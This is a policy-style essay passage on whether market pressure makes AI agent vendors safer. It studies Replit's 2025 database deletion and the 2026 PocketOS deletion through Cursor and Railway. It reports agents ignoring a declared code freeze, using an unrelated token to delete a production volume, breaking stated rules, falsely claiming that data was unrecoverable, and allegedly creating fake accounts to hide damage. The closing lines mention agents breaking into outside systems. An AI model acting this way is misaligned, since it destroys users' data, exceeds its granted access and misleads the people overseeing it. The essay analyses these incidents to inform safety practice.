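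This shortfall reduces safety if the firms don't make it up. In Tsoy's model, firms add to the provider's safety work until they reach their own target. As long as they do, a provider that does less makes safety more expensive for them but doesn't reduce it. If they rely entirely on the provider, its shortfall makes their products less safe. An agent vendor that cannot retrain the model it rents is closer to the second case, although it can still add access limits and backups.

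Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that extra safety work never makes the product less useful. This assumption fits an AI agent's own restraint better than it fits asking the user for approval, since every additional prompt takes the user's time.

For AI agents, the model's most important assumption is that accidents cost the firm money. If customers notice only a quarter of an agent's errors, or blame the vendor for only a quarter, b falls to a quarter of its value. If β is 1, each firm's target for safety data then halves. If nobody traces errors to the vendor, the target falls to zero. Tsoy's result is therefore consistent with Akerlof's. Competition can raise spending on safety where buyers see and punish failures, but otherwise it gives little protection.

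### When one vendor's failure hurts them all

Buyers may also punish the wrong companies. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers can often judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one firm's product. This leads to the problem Klein and Leffler described, in which each firm lets its quality slip because the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation.

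Suppose there are ten vendors of similar size, and a serious failure at any of them costs the industry $50 million in business. If the public cannot tell the vendors apart, each loses $5 million. The $2 million safeguard from the earlier example, which lowers one vendor's chance of such a failure by 30 percentage points, saves the industry an expected $15 million. The vendor that pays for it saves only $1.5 million of that, so none of the ten builds one.

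Trout's main example is American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The owners of other plants realized that the public would judge them all by the worst operator. They pressed for a quick settlement when a lawsuit between the plant's owner and its manufacturer began to expose damaging details. They also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers the institute unusually effective, but it had the threat of federal regulation behind it, and the companies created it only after the accident. So a shared reputation can lead companies to hide problems as well as fix them.

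Private signals of quality could weaken the incentive to free-ride. In the example, the safeguard becomes worth building once the vendor that fails bears more than about 13% of the industry's loss. Trout argues that insurers can help buyers tell vendors apart, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a product, which makes its assessment more credible than the vendor's own. Several companies already sell insurance for AI products.

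Insurance could also address the problem of rare failures. An insurer covering 1,000 companies like the one above would see about 600 claims a year from the careless agent and 120 from the careful one. If it set premiums to match, a buyer could see the difference in risk without waiting years for a failure. This works only for losses that customers notice and the policy covers, and last year's claims could be a poor guide to how often a new model fails.

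Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution about the hopeful part of the argument. But Trout also acknowledges that current insurance covers only small and medium losses to customers, and that it is too early to know whether this cover makes vendors more careful. Trout does not expect suitable cover for catastrophes to appear unless governments require it.

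### Which failures each theory covers

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Competition should handle the frequent failures that hurt customers fairly well. A company that stopped its model from inventing facts, for example, would win business from rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, since a careless company may go years without one. Trout's example of a rare, large accident to customers is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a company's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns.

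Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts. They write that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many possible harms from AI fall on people other than the customer. A company that delays a release to run more tests also risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence about how well these work over time.

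The law may not make up for the weak market incentive. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability rules suit these systems, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and because the model developer, application maker, business using the application and individual user may all share responsibility. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. They do not estimate how much safety spending is lost as a result, so their account supports the race-to-the-bottom argument without showing how large the effect is.

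The argument that the market corrects vendors therefore applies best to losses that customers notice quickly, can put a price on and can trace to one company. A deleted production database often fits, especially if one company supplied both the agent and the hosting. Tsoy's competing firms have a reason to prevent such losses, and so does a vendor that expects them to reduce its future sales.

Akerlof's argument applies to problems that buyers cannot observe, such as a failure rate that is low but still matters, a slow data leak, or a bug that appears months after the agent wrote the code. The theory of shared reputation applies when a failure becomes public but people cannot tell which vendors are safer. If an agent breaks into the systems of a company that never bought it, that company may know exactly what happened but cannot respond by taking its business away from the vendor.

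The 2025 deletion on Replit's platform was a favourable test for the market argument because the customer saw the loss, knew which company to blame and told the public. If Replit's safeguards lasted, that would support the argument for similar failures, but it would be little evidence about leaks or harm to outsiders. The argument would be in much more doubt if the safeguards weakened over time, because few failures give buyers a better chance to react.

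## How Replit changed its product after the 2025 database deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was nine days into building an app for it on Replit by "vibe coding", or describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write the code. On 18 July he announced on X that the agent had deleted his entire database. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces the post.

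Lemkin reported on SaaStr that he lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway, after some of its database queries came back empty. The platform had no way to enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation and depended on the model following it.

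The commands reached live data because the app had a single database for building, testing and real use. Lemkin writes that it had never occurred to him that all three could share one.

After deleting the database, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version, but he recovered the data. SaaStr's account links the false claim to the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation. The agent's own explanation for the deletion, that it had "panicked", is less useful. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data then lies*, a newsletter item from Leo's Lightbulbs, says the agent also invented about 4,000 fake user accounts to hide the damage, but Lemkin's account on SaaStr doesn't mention this.

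### What Replit released, and when

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on Sunday 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible". He wrote that his staff had worked through the weekend and had begun rolling out separate development and production databases. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes him as saying that Replit had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

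Replit made further changes over the next three months. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, covers Replit's two July posts about them in *July 2025 Summaries*, and Replit's changelogs cover the later releases.

| Date in 2025 | What changed | Form of caution |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Separate databases enter beta for new apps, with existing apps to follow | Access limits |
| 29 July | A post on the deletion presents whole-project rollback and an agent that checks the documentation before answering | Recovery |
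| 8 August | Replit adds recommendations on when to roll back | Recovery |
| 5 September | Replit releases Plan Mode, for discussing and planning work before building | Access limits |
| 24 October | Replit adds an automatic checkpoint when a user moves from planning to building | Recovery |

Replit's changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025) confirms that the agent could by then use the company's documentation. In the same release, Replit redesigned the database pane to make the two databases easier to tell apart.

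None of these changes enforces a code freeze. Masad had written that Replit heard the "code freeze" complaint "loud and clear", and the company responded with Plan Mode. Tessl, which makes AI coding tools, describes the mode as read-only, so Lemkin could have kept discussing his app during the freeze without risking the code. But while the mode was still in development, he objected that it would not enforce a freeze. It protects the code only while the user stays in it. Once the user returns to building, nothing enforces an instruction to leave something alone, and the model may not follow it.

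Separate databases provide part of what he wanted. The agent can ignore an instruction and rewrite code in the editor, but this doesn't change the customer records in the production database.

### What can still reach live data

Current versions of Replit automatically create a production database when a user first publishes an app, if the development database contains data.

The agent can't modify the production database, but for most apps it can read the data through a read replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes. The agent can therefore investigate a fault in the live app but can't repeat the commands that emptied Lemkin's tables. The user can still edit production records by hand after turning on a setting.

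Structural changes, such as a deleted column, still reach production when the user publishes. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* summarizes an engineering post on how this works. Replit chose drizzle-kit, a deterministic tool, to handle the changes, so this step does not depend on a language model's judgement.

The publishing screen flags any change that could remove data. The user can test the app against a copy of production that includes the changes, and Replit applies them to production only after the user approves. This comes close to calibrated asking, because the agent can change the development database freely and Replit asks the user when live data is at stake. The process still depends on an attentive user. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing drops the column's data.

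The protection is also limited to databases that Replit manages. Some apps store their live data with another company and keep the connection details in Replit's "Secrets" panel, which the agent can check. Replit's statement that the agent cannot modify production does not cover those databases, so their safety depends on what access the stored password gives.

Existing apps got separate development and production databases later than new ones. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, the owner of a live app found that the database holding real customer data was now labeled "Development Database", with no production database beside it. Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far and that Replit was still working on moving existing apps over, which left the owner's data at the same risk as before.

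Replit's current documentation suggests that the move took a long time. If an app's development database is still on the older system, hosted by Neon, the user has to switch on a production database in the publishing settings. Replit upgrades these apps automatically, but only when someone opens them in the editor. Under the old system, copying an app left the copy and the original connected to the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after the deletion. The separation therefore passes the test of becoming the default for new apps, but it reached many old apps late.

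Some users did not want separate development and production databases. One wrote in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* that he understood the reasons for having two but found it "a little annoying" during active development, and asked how to go back. Another user suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would give the agent access to the real data again. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a user who loved the separation still wanted an easy way to copy real data into development for testing.

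These complaints are the kind of pressure that the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts, but Replit kept the separation anyway.

### Whether the deletion caused the separation

Replit had announced separate development and production databases two months before Lemkin lost his database, in a blog post titled *Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding*. Plushcap's summary of the post lists this separation among the features Replit was introducing, along with security scans, a history of app versions and a sandbox to stop the agent from erasing key files.

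Plushcap's index dates the post to 15 May 2025, and first-hand pages from Replit's partners support that date. Semgrep, whose software runs the security scans, announced on 15 May that they were available "starting today" (Li, 2025, *From idea to (secure) app*). Neon reproduces a post from the same day in which Matt Palmer, a regular author on Replit's blog, announced the launch of "a series of features to help you vibe code safely".

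Replit didn't release the separate databases that week. Its 16 May changelog describes a release devoted to safety and security, including the scans and the version history, but doesn't mention separate databases.

By early July 2025, Replit was testing separate databases for development and production. In a forum thread, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, someone asked how to update a live game without corrupting players' progress. A reply said a Replit employee was testing this separation and linked to her post on X inviting people to join. The number in the post's address encodes its creation time and dates it to 2 July 2025, sixteen days before Lemkin's announcement. Another thread, *Multiple Databases?*, attributes the reply to a user named kody-replit, presumably an employee, and adds that the beta would run for about another week.

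The deletion probably hastened the feature's release, but Replit already had the idea and had started the engineering work. Masad's description of weekend work fits a team finishing something nearly ready, and the feature entered wider beta one day after his apology. Engineers could hardly have designed, built and tested a new database system for a hosting platform between Friday and Monday.

It is harder to tell how much the deletion sped up the release. If the earlier test was due to end in mid-July, a wider release may have been only days away. But nine weeks had already passed since the May announcement, and a feature can stay in beta for a long time without outside pressure to release it. SaaStr's claim that the incident "catalyzed" the improvements is fair if it refers to their timing.

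Replit released the rollback system in May, before the July deletion, and it did more than any other safeguard to limit the damage. According to Neon's page, written around the time of the May launch, each checkpoint already saved the database along with the code. The platform could therefore restore Lemkin's data, regardless of what the agent told him.

The deletion is a more plausible cause of the two smaller changes, an agent that consults the documentation and a planning mode. Plushcap's summaries of the May post, and of Replit's July posts from before the deletion, mention neither. Both changes address specific complaints in Lemkin's account, and Masad himself linked the planning mode to the code freeze. But Replit had another reason to add a planning mode, since customers could increasingly expect one from any coding agent. Tessl notes that Anthropic had added one to Claude Code in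 June and that Continue, a smaller rival, had followed.

This sequence gives some support to the idea that markets reward caution, though through customer demand that predated the public failure. Before Lemkin's story, Replit was advertising itself as the safest place for vibe coding, and its users were already asking for separate databases. One had warned on the forum that an untested change could destroy a live database. Another had learned from Replit's support staff that the only way to get two databases was to set up a second project and copy the code across. Customers with live apps could see this danger and describe the remedy, so Replit had a commercial reason to provide it. They would have found it much harder to ask for a lower rate of rare mistakes.

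### Longer runs behind firmer limits

Replit kept expanding what its agent could do while it added these safeguards. On 22 July, two days after Masad's apology, it released Queue, which lets users line up further requests while the agent is still working. On 10 September, five days after the changelog that introduced Plan Mode, it launched Agent 3. Replit advertised that it could work autonomously for up to 200 minutes, compared with 20 for its predecessor. The company also announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion.

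A run ten times as long gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake before anyone checks its work. If it takes two actions a minute, a user who returns at the end has 400 actions to check instead of 40. Agent 3 came with a live monitoring feature for users who want to watch, and the agent also tests the app in a real browser and fixes the faults it finds. Those tests can catch a broken page, but they are less likely to catch an unwanted action that runs without error, such as deleting old records that the user meant to keep.

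Nine days later, Replit introduced four levels of autonomy (*September 19, 2025*, 2025). At the lowest level, the agent only carries out a list of tasks. The second adds a review of the code, the third adds a review of the whole app, and the highest allows "completely autonomous planning". Users choose the level, so the same update let cautious customers restrict the agent and others give it more freedom.

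The trend continued in 2026. Tessl's *Replit launches Security Agent to scan and fix vulnerabilities in AI-built apps* describes updates that coordinate several agents working on different parts of an app in parallel. The Security Agent audits the code that such agents produce, using both AI and conventional scanning tools. Tessl concludes that these changes hand more of the development process to the agents.

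Better recovery made it easier for Replit to defend longer agent runs. Neon's page explains how the rollback worked when Replit introduced it. Neon kept a history of every change to the database, typically for up to seven days. When a user previewed an old checkpoint, Neon created a "branch", a version of the database as it stood at that checkpoint, without copying all the data. Replit loaded the matching code and reset the agent's memory to the same point. If the user then chose to roll back, the branch replaced the current database.

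Rolling back had a serious drawback when development and production shared one database. Suppose Ruth's agent empties her customer table at 3 p.m. and the last checkpoint is from 9 a.m. Rolling back restores the customers but removes every booking made since. With separate databases, the agent's mistake happens in the development copy, which has no real bookings, so she can roll back without hesitating. Separating the databases made recovery easier and less often necessary, and recovery can sometimes replace asking the user before acting.

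Replit's support staff can restore a production database for up to seven days after someone deletes it by mistake. After that, the deletion is permanent, so a small business that closes for two weeks could miss the window.

Replit has kept its access limits and extended its recovery features while reducing how often a person needs to supervise the agent. Users are now clearly better protected against the kind of loss Lemkin suffered, because running longer does not give the agent a way to write to the production database. The separation between development and production databases has also remained in place through Agent 3 and later releases, which counts against the prediction that safeguards weaken once news coverage fades.

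Replit's safeguards are strongest against database deletion, but customers may be more exposed than before to other kinds of harm. Agent 3 can build Slack and Telegram bots and scheduled automations, and a rollback cannot recall the messages they send.

Users have continued to report database problems on Replit's forum. One thread, active in November 2025, is titled "Database gone", though a title is weak evidence of what went wrong. In a thread from April 2026, a user reports that the agent ran a command that altered a database account, which locked the app out of its database for more than ten hours. If that report is right, an agent could still take a live app offline without deleting any records.

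### Whether customers punished Replit

Lemkin had more reason to leave than any other customer, and according to Leo's Lightbulbs, he vowed never to trust Replit again. But within about a week, he was reportedly still using it. He went on to build more than ten applications on the platform, and in 2026 he hosted Masad.

His comments in the first days suggested that he might stay. He told Fortune that the fixes were "good, important steps on a journey", and that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent when it claimed that the data was gone. He had learned to check the agent's claims, so he could be more careful without changing supplier. SaaStr similarly advised other businesses to use such tools for prototypes and less important applications, and to keep traditional methods for critical systems. A customer who follows this advice still pays the vendor, but perhaps less, and keeps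 the most valuable data elsewhere, a mild punishment that a count of lost customers would miss.

Lemkin's return shows that a vendor can publicly delete a customer's live data and still keep the customer. Customers may stay because moving is difficult, and Replit has worked to keep them. In *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention in vibe coding*, an interview by the private-company research firm Sacra, the Replit executive recalls that people used to build an app and then move it to a larger hosting company, which was one reason Replit built its own hosting. But difficulty moving is a less likely explanation for Lemkin's return, because he could easily have started each new application elsewhere and he kept choosing Replit.

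Lemkin's reaction is a poor guide to how other customers would react. He got his data back, along with a refund and a personal message from the chief executive, and fixes for most of his complaints were available or promised within days. An unknown customer could expect less. In the forum thread about the live game, a user whose published app was failing complained of getting no answer after contacting support three or four times. Lemkin also had an audience that wanted to hear how the story continued, so he had more reason to carry on than Ruth would. His case is no evidence about people who read the story and never signed up.

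Revenue covers more customers but is difficult to interpret. *Replit Vibe Coding*, a guide by the software contractor TMS Outsource, cites Sacra's estimate that Replit's annual recurring revenue rose from $16 million at the end of 2024 to about $253 million by October 2025. The estimate is second-hand and extends only about three months past the deletion. Still, Replit's revenue would be unlikely to grow almost sixteenfold in ten months if customers were leaving in large numbers.

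Smaller losses would not show in Replit's revenue figures. Growth at that pace averages about 32% a month, so if the deletion had cost Replit 5% of its revenue overnight, new business would have replaced it in less than a week. Klein and Leffler warned about this situation, in which the steady arrival of new buyers weakens the threat that existing ones will leave.

Replit was also changing its prices at the time. Plushcap's July summaries describe a switch from flat rates to charges based on how much work the agent does, starting on 18 June for new users and 2 July for existing ones. Some heavy users expected to pay more. Part of the rise in revenue may therefore have come from larger bills, and some of the customers who left that summer may have left because of their bills rather than the deletion of Lemkin's database. Monthly cancellations, split between customers with and without live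 data on the platform, would be a much better measure of whether the deletion hurt Replit's business.

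## What changed after other agents deleted data

Replit had supplied both the agent and the database it deleted, so it was clear which company should respond. The failure at PocketOS, a small software company, on 24 April 2026 involved three vendors. Cursor supplied the coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. Of the three, only Railway is known to have changed its product in the following week.

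### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. A day after the deletion, its founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. It found that some login details there did not match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

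To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets software send instructions to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, but it also allowed every other action available to his account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane says that Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too, and that the whole deletion took nine seconds.

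The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. PocketOS had restored its newest available backup, but it was three months old, so the rental companies had no record of recent bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Much of this harm fell on rental companies and drivers who had never chosen Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

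On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS lost about three days to disruption and emergency work but kept its records.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the command it sent, though such explanations are unreliable. The rule the agent said it had broken is more informative. As quoted, the rule forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A careful reader would have seen that the rule's purpose covered the volume too, but its wording did not. Nothing enforced the rule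 either, and the same was true of the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored.

Crane doesn't say whether he had let Cursor run commands without approval. One commenter on Tom's Hardware assumed that users like him set their agents to confirm everything automatically. If Crane did, he gave up a chance to stop the command, though perhaps not a good one. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a prompt showing it would not have told him that the volume held live data.

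### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but its agent ran one anyway. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they put every customer with live data on the platform at risk. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's fuller account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote instead that Railway's API had accepted the command because it carried a valid token, as it would have from any other program. Customers' automated scripts depend on the API working this way.

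That is a fair defence of an interface built for scripts, where a programmer decides in advance what each command will do, but an agent chooses its commands as it goes. Railway's defence is weaker on the deletion itself, because the company already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, and had not given software the same protection.

Crane also wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's developer guide, *Public API*, describes one such narrower token, a project token that works in only one environment of one project.

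A project token would have protected Crane's other projects, but the agent might still have been able to use it to delete the database's volume. If the web addresses belonged to the live product, Crane would have needed a token for the production environment, where the database was. The guide describes no token that can change addresses but not delete volumes, although outside apps can request specific permissions from a user through a separate login system.

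Other people blamed Crane. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user thought customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane had also relied on his host for recent backups. He could have reduced both risks himself, but he says Railway never warned him how much the token could do.

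### A cheap fix

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The company now schedules each deletion, emails the owner a link for restoring the volume, and erases the data only after the 48 hours have passed. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May, seven days after an agent deleted a production database, and gave that deletion as the reason.

Railway already had most of the code it needed. In a separate post on the delay, Abdelwahab shows simplified code that calculates when a deletion is due and delays deletions by default. Railway mainly had to send API requests through the same process. The running cost is also low. Keeping a year-old volume for two more days adds about half a percent to its total storage time.

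Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters such as a data centre fire, whether or not customers have set up backups. If this account is right, Crane was wrong to think that the only recent copies were gone, but Railway could not tell him so for more than 30 hours.

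The deletion is a more convincing cause of the new delay than Replit's accident was of its separate databases, which Replit had announced two months before the accident. The delay also applied to customers by default.

After the change, a customer named meirelon mistook the delay for a fault. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained of running the deletion command repeatedly and being told each time that it had succeeded, while the volumes remained visible. Railway explained that the volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period. The protection is worth a little confusion, but complaints like this could tempt a vendor to shorten the delay.

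Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong, because the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the data may be gone. Asking before a risky deletion can therefore still be worthwhile. The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so an agent with the database's password could empty the tables without triggering it.

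### The same command eleven days earlier

Another Railway customer had lost a production database through the same API command on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), describes finding two volumes attached to one database and deleting the wrong one while trying to fix the conflict. The post doesn't mention an agent.

A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API's documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website. The employee offered no recovery and mentioned no plan to change the command. Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it for some time.

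If Railway's off-site copies cover every customer, this database may have been recoverable too. The employee mentions a duplicate thread, where the customer may have received more help. But in this forum thread, Railway treated the loss as the expected result of a documented command. When Crane lost his database to the same command, the company recovered his data, then changed the command for everyone.

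The two cases suggest that publicity made a large difference, but they also differ in other ways. Crane's database served many businesses, he reached the chief executive directly, and he had contacted lawyers. Railway may also have found a second loss in two weeks harder to dismiss than the first. And the company had reason to expect more such mistakes, because an agent had made this one and customers were handing more of their work to agents.

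### Whether blaming the user weakens the response

A vendor that can blame the user for a failure has less to fear from it, so it might do less about it. This fits the 13 April case, in which the customer admitted choosing the wrong volume, the employee pointed to the documentation, and the command stayed the same.

Railway did not accept full responsibility for Crane's loss. Abdelwahab emphasized that the token was valid and that the agent had misinterpreted its task, but Railway still added the safeguard. Evidently, a vendor can deny that its product malfunctioned and still make it safer. It may even prefer to do so, because it admits less fault by describing a fix as protection against other companies' agents than by describing it as the repair of a defect.

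Blaming the agent also let Railway promote its own products for agents, which take up much of Abdelwahab's post. They include an assistant that shows users destructive changes for review, and a connection for outside agents that needs no token stored on disk. Crane had warned readers against using that connection, saying it relied on the same permissions that had failed him. Abdelwahab describes narrower access, with users choosing which projects an agent can reach, tokens that expire quickly and a fixed set of tools. He concludes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", but this goes too far, because an agent limited to a fixed set of tools can still use one of them on the wrong project.

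### What Railway left alone

Crane's post contained a list of demands, so it is possible to see which of them a vendor under public pressure chose to meet.

He wanted tokens that customers could limit by type of action. Months before the deletion, mariocodesforfun had asked on the forum, in *API Token Read Only Access*, whether Railway offered a token that could read data but not change it, and was told that tokens inherit the user's own access. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create tokens, but according to Railway's current guide, an account token can still perform any action its owner can. The guide describes this as the broadest kind of token and warns customers not to share it.

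He also wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway now has one for deleting individual files in a volume. Its command-line program refuses to run that command for an AI agent and requires a person to run it. The instructions list no such refusal for deleting a whole volume, which holds far more than a file, and they include an option to skip the confirmation. Railway may require a person only for deletions it can't undo, if it can restore a volume for 48 hours but can't restore a file. It doesn't give its reason or say when it added the refusal.

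Crane asked as well for a published commitment on how quickly Railway would recover lost data. Abdelwahab's post doesn't offer one.

The contrast between the delay and the tokens is good evidence that the work a fix requires affects whether a vendor makes it. Crane complained about both in the same post, so differences in blame or press coverage cannot easily explain why Railway added the delay within a week but left the tokens unchanged. The delay reused existing code and left most customers' scripts working. Limiting tokens by type of action would require Railway to sort every command into permissions and persuade customers to replace tokens that already worked. Railway may also have decided that the delay was enough, since a token with too much power is less dangerous once deleted volumes can be restored.

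### Silence from Cursor and Anthropic

Tom's Hardware reported around the end of April, after Railway had published its account, that it had seen and heard nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Its reporting covers only the first week. Either company could have changed its product without announcing it, and a change to a model's training would take longer than a week to reach users.

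Even so, the difference between Cursor and Railway is large. Crane named Cursor as prominently as Railway in his account and accused it of a pattern of failures. He wrote that in December 2025 an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", even though it was in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to prevent changes. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. He also mentioned a user who lost a dissertation and a deletion that cost $57,000, but gave too few details to judge how Cursor had responded.

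Cursor and Anthropic would have found this failure harder to prevent than Railway. Cursor could have stopped the agent before it sent the command, but it would first have had to recognize a deletion inside a message to another company's system, and it could not tell from the volume's ID whether the data was live. Anthropic could train its models to check before deleting things, but training only makes mistakes less likely. Railway knew which database was using the volume and could keep the data even after the command arrived. Its fix works whichever agent sends the command, and it also protects people who make the same mistake as antjanlaban.

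Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions doesn't excuse the other two vendors, because it doesn't protect a Cursor user whose data is with another host or on a laptop. If each vendor waits for the company with the easiest fix to act, customers get safeguards one at a time, and only where an agent has already done damage. The agent would still tend to search unrelated files for passwords, and the next one it finds might open an email account or a payment system, where a delay on deletions wouldn't help.

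The table sets these responses beside Replit's.

| Case and vendor | Loss | Who was blamed | Response and delay | Form of caution added | Did the default change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Over 1,200 executive records, later recovered | Replit and its agent | Apology after two days, separate databases in wider beta after three | Access limits and recovery | Yes for new apps, much later for many old ones |
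| Railway, 13 April 2026, no agent mentioned | A production database, which staff called unrecoverable | The customer, who admitted the mistake | A reply pointing to the documentation | None at the time | No |
| Railway, PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | A production database and its backups, recovered after three days | Railway and Cursor by Crane, the agent by Railway | Delayed deletion announced after seven days | Recovery | Yes, for all volume deletions through the API |
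| Cursor, PocketOS | The same | Cursor, by Crane | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement after about a week | None reported | No change reported |
| Anthropic, PocketOS | The same | Crane left the question for later | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement after about a week | None reported | No change reported |

### More agents, fewer stops

Railway did not become more cautious about agents in general. In a later post, *State of Railway*, Cody De Arkland wrote that the company wanted to be the "most friction free place" for agents to build and run software. It had changed many of its command-line tools so that they no longer needed human input, and shortened the process for an agent to sign up a new user and put an app online. De Arkland reported that tens of thousands of users a week managed Railway entirely through agents.

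He also describes Guardrails, rules that a company's administrators can impose on everyone in their workspace. One rule restricts which organizations' code an agent or a person can put online, and blocks the action if Railway cannot verify the source. Abdelwahab had described two others, which limit public web addresses and network connections. None of the three concerns deletion, and administrators have to turn them on. Replit had similarly lengthened agent runs while tightening limits on live data. Both companies added safeguards partly to make customers comfortable with giving agents more to do.

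Customers seem to have accepted this. Crane had urged readers to reconsider using Railway, but when he announced the recovery he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service and wanted to help improve it. Lemkin had similarly softened towards Replit after getting his data back. On the forum, sungkhum asked whether Railway planned to change the weaknesses that Crane had described, and replied "Perfect, thank you!" on hearing about the two-day delay. Another user in that thread had added an extra backup tool to a project after reading Crane's post. This behavior fits the market argument, since these customers heard about a failure and asked the vendor what it would do. But one visible fix quickly satisfied them, while the tokens stayed the same.

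### The failures nobody posts about

Lemkin and Crane are unusual victims because both ran companies, wrote well about what had happened and got a reply from a chief executive. Cases like theirs reach the press because they make good stories, and vendors have most reason to respond to failures that get press coverage. A collection of publicized failures will therefore make vendors look more responsive than they are.

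Studying only public cases can greatly overstate how often vendors respond. Suppose agents cause 100 serious deletions and ten become public. If vendors add a safeguard after 80% of the public cases and 10% of the others, they respond to 17 of the 100, but someone who studied only the public cases would put the response rate at 80%. The true rate among agent vendors is unknown. The thread by antjanlaban is a rare example of how a vendor may treat a customer whose loss never becomes news.

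There is also some bias in the other direction, because a vendor may quietly fix a weakness after a private complaint, and no outsider would connect the fix with the failure. A vendor's silence is also hard to record. In the PocketOS case, it is on record only because Tom's Hardware returned to the story and noted what Cursor and Anthropic had not said.

Incident databases have the same problems because they draw heavily on press reports. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists the PocketOS deletion with Cursor as the developer, although the largest known fix came from Railway. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. The 30-hour figure seems to come from his post, where it is how long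 he had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data.

Several news reports of one failure may also rely on a single source. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attributes its account of the deletion to Crane, and Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* quotes his post at length. Railway's account confirms the command and the token, but Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand and what it wrote afterwards.

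Railway could supply much better figures. Each time a customer uses the link to restore a volume, the company learns of a regretted deletion, whether or not the customer has an audience. If it published the number of restorations, and how many followed an agent's command, outsiders could begin to see how often agents make this mistake.

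## Training pauses and a cancelled release after the 2026 agent break-ins

Railway and Replit were responding to customers who had lost data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded after agents being tested entered the systems of outside organisations. Most of the victims were third parties, who can't punish a vendor by taking their business elsewhere. Even so, both companies stopped important work, and OpenAI cancelled a release.

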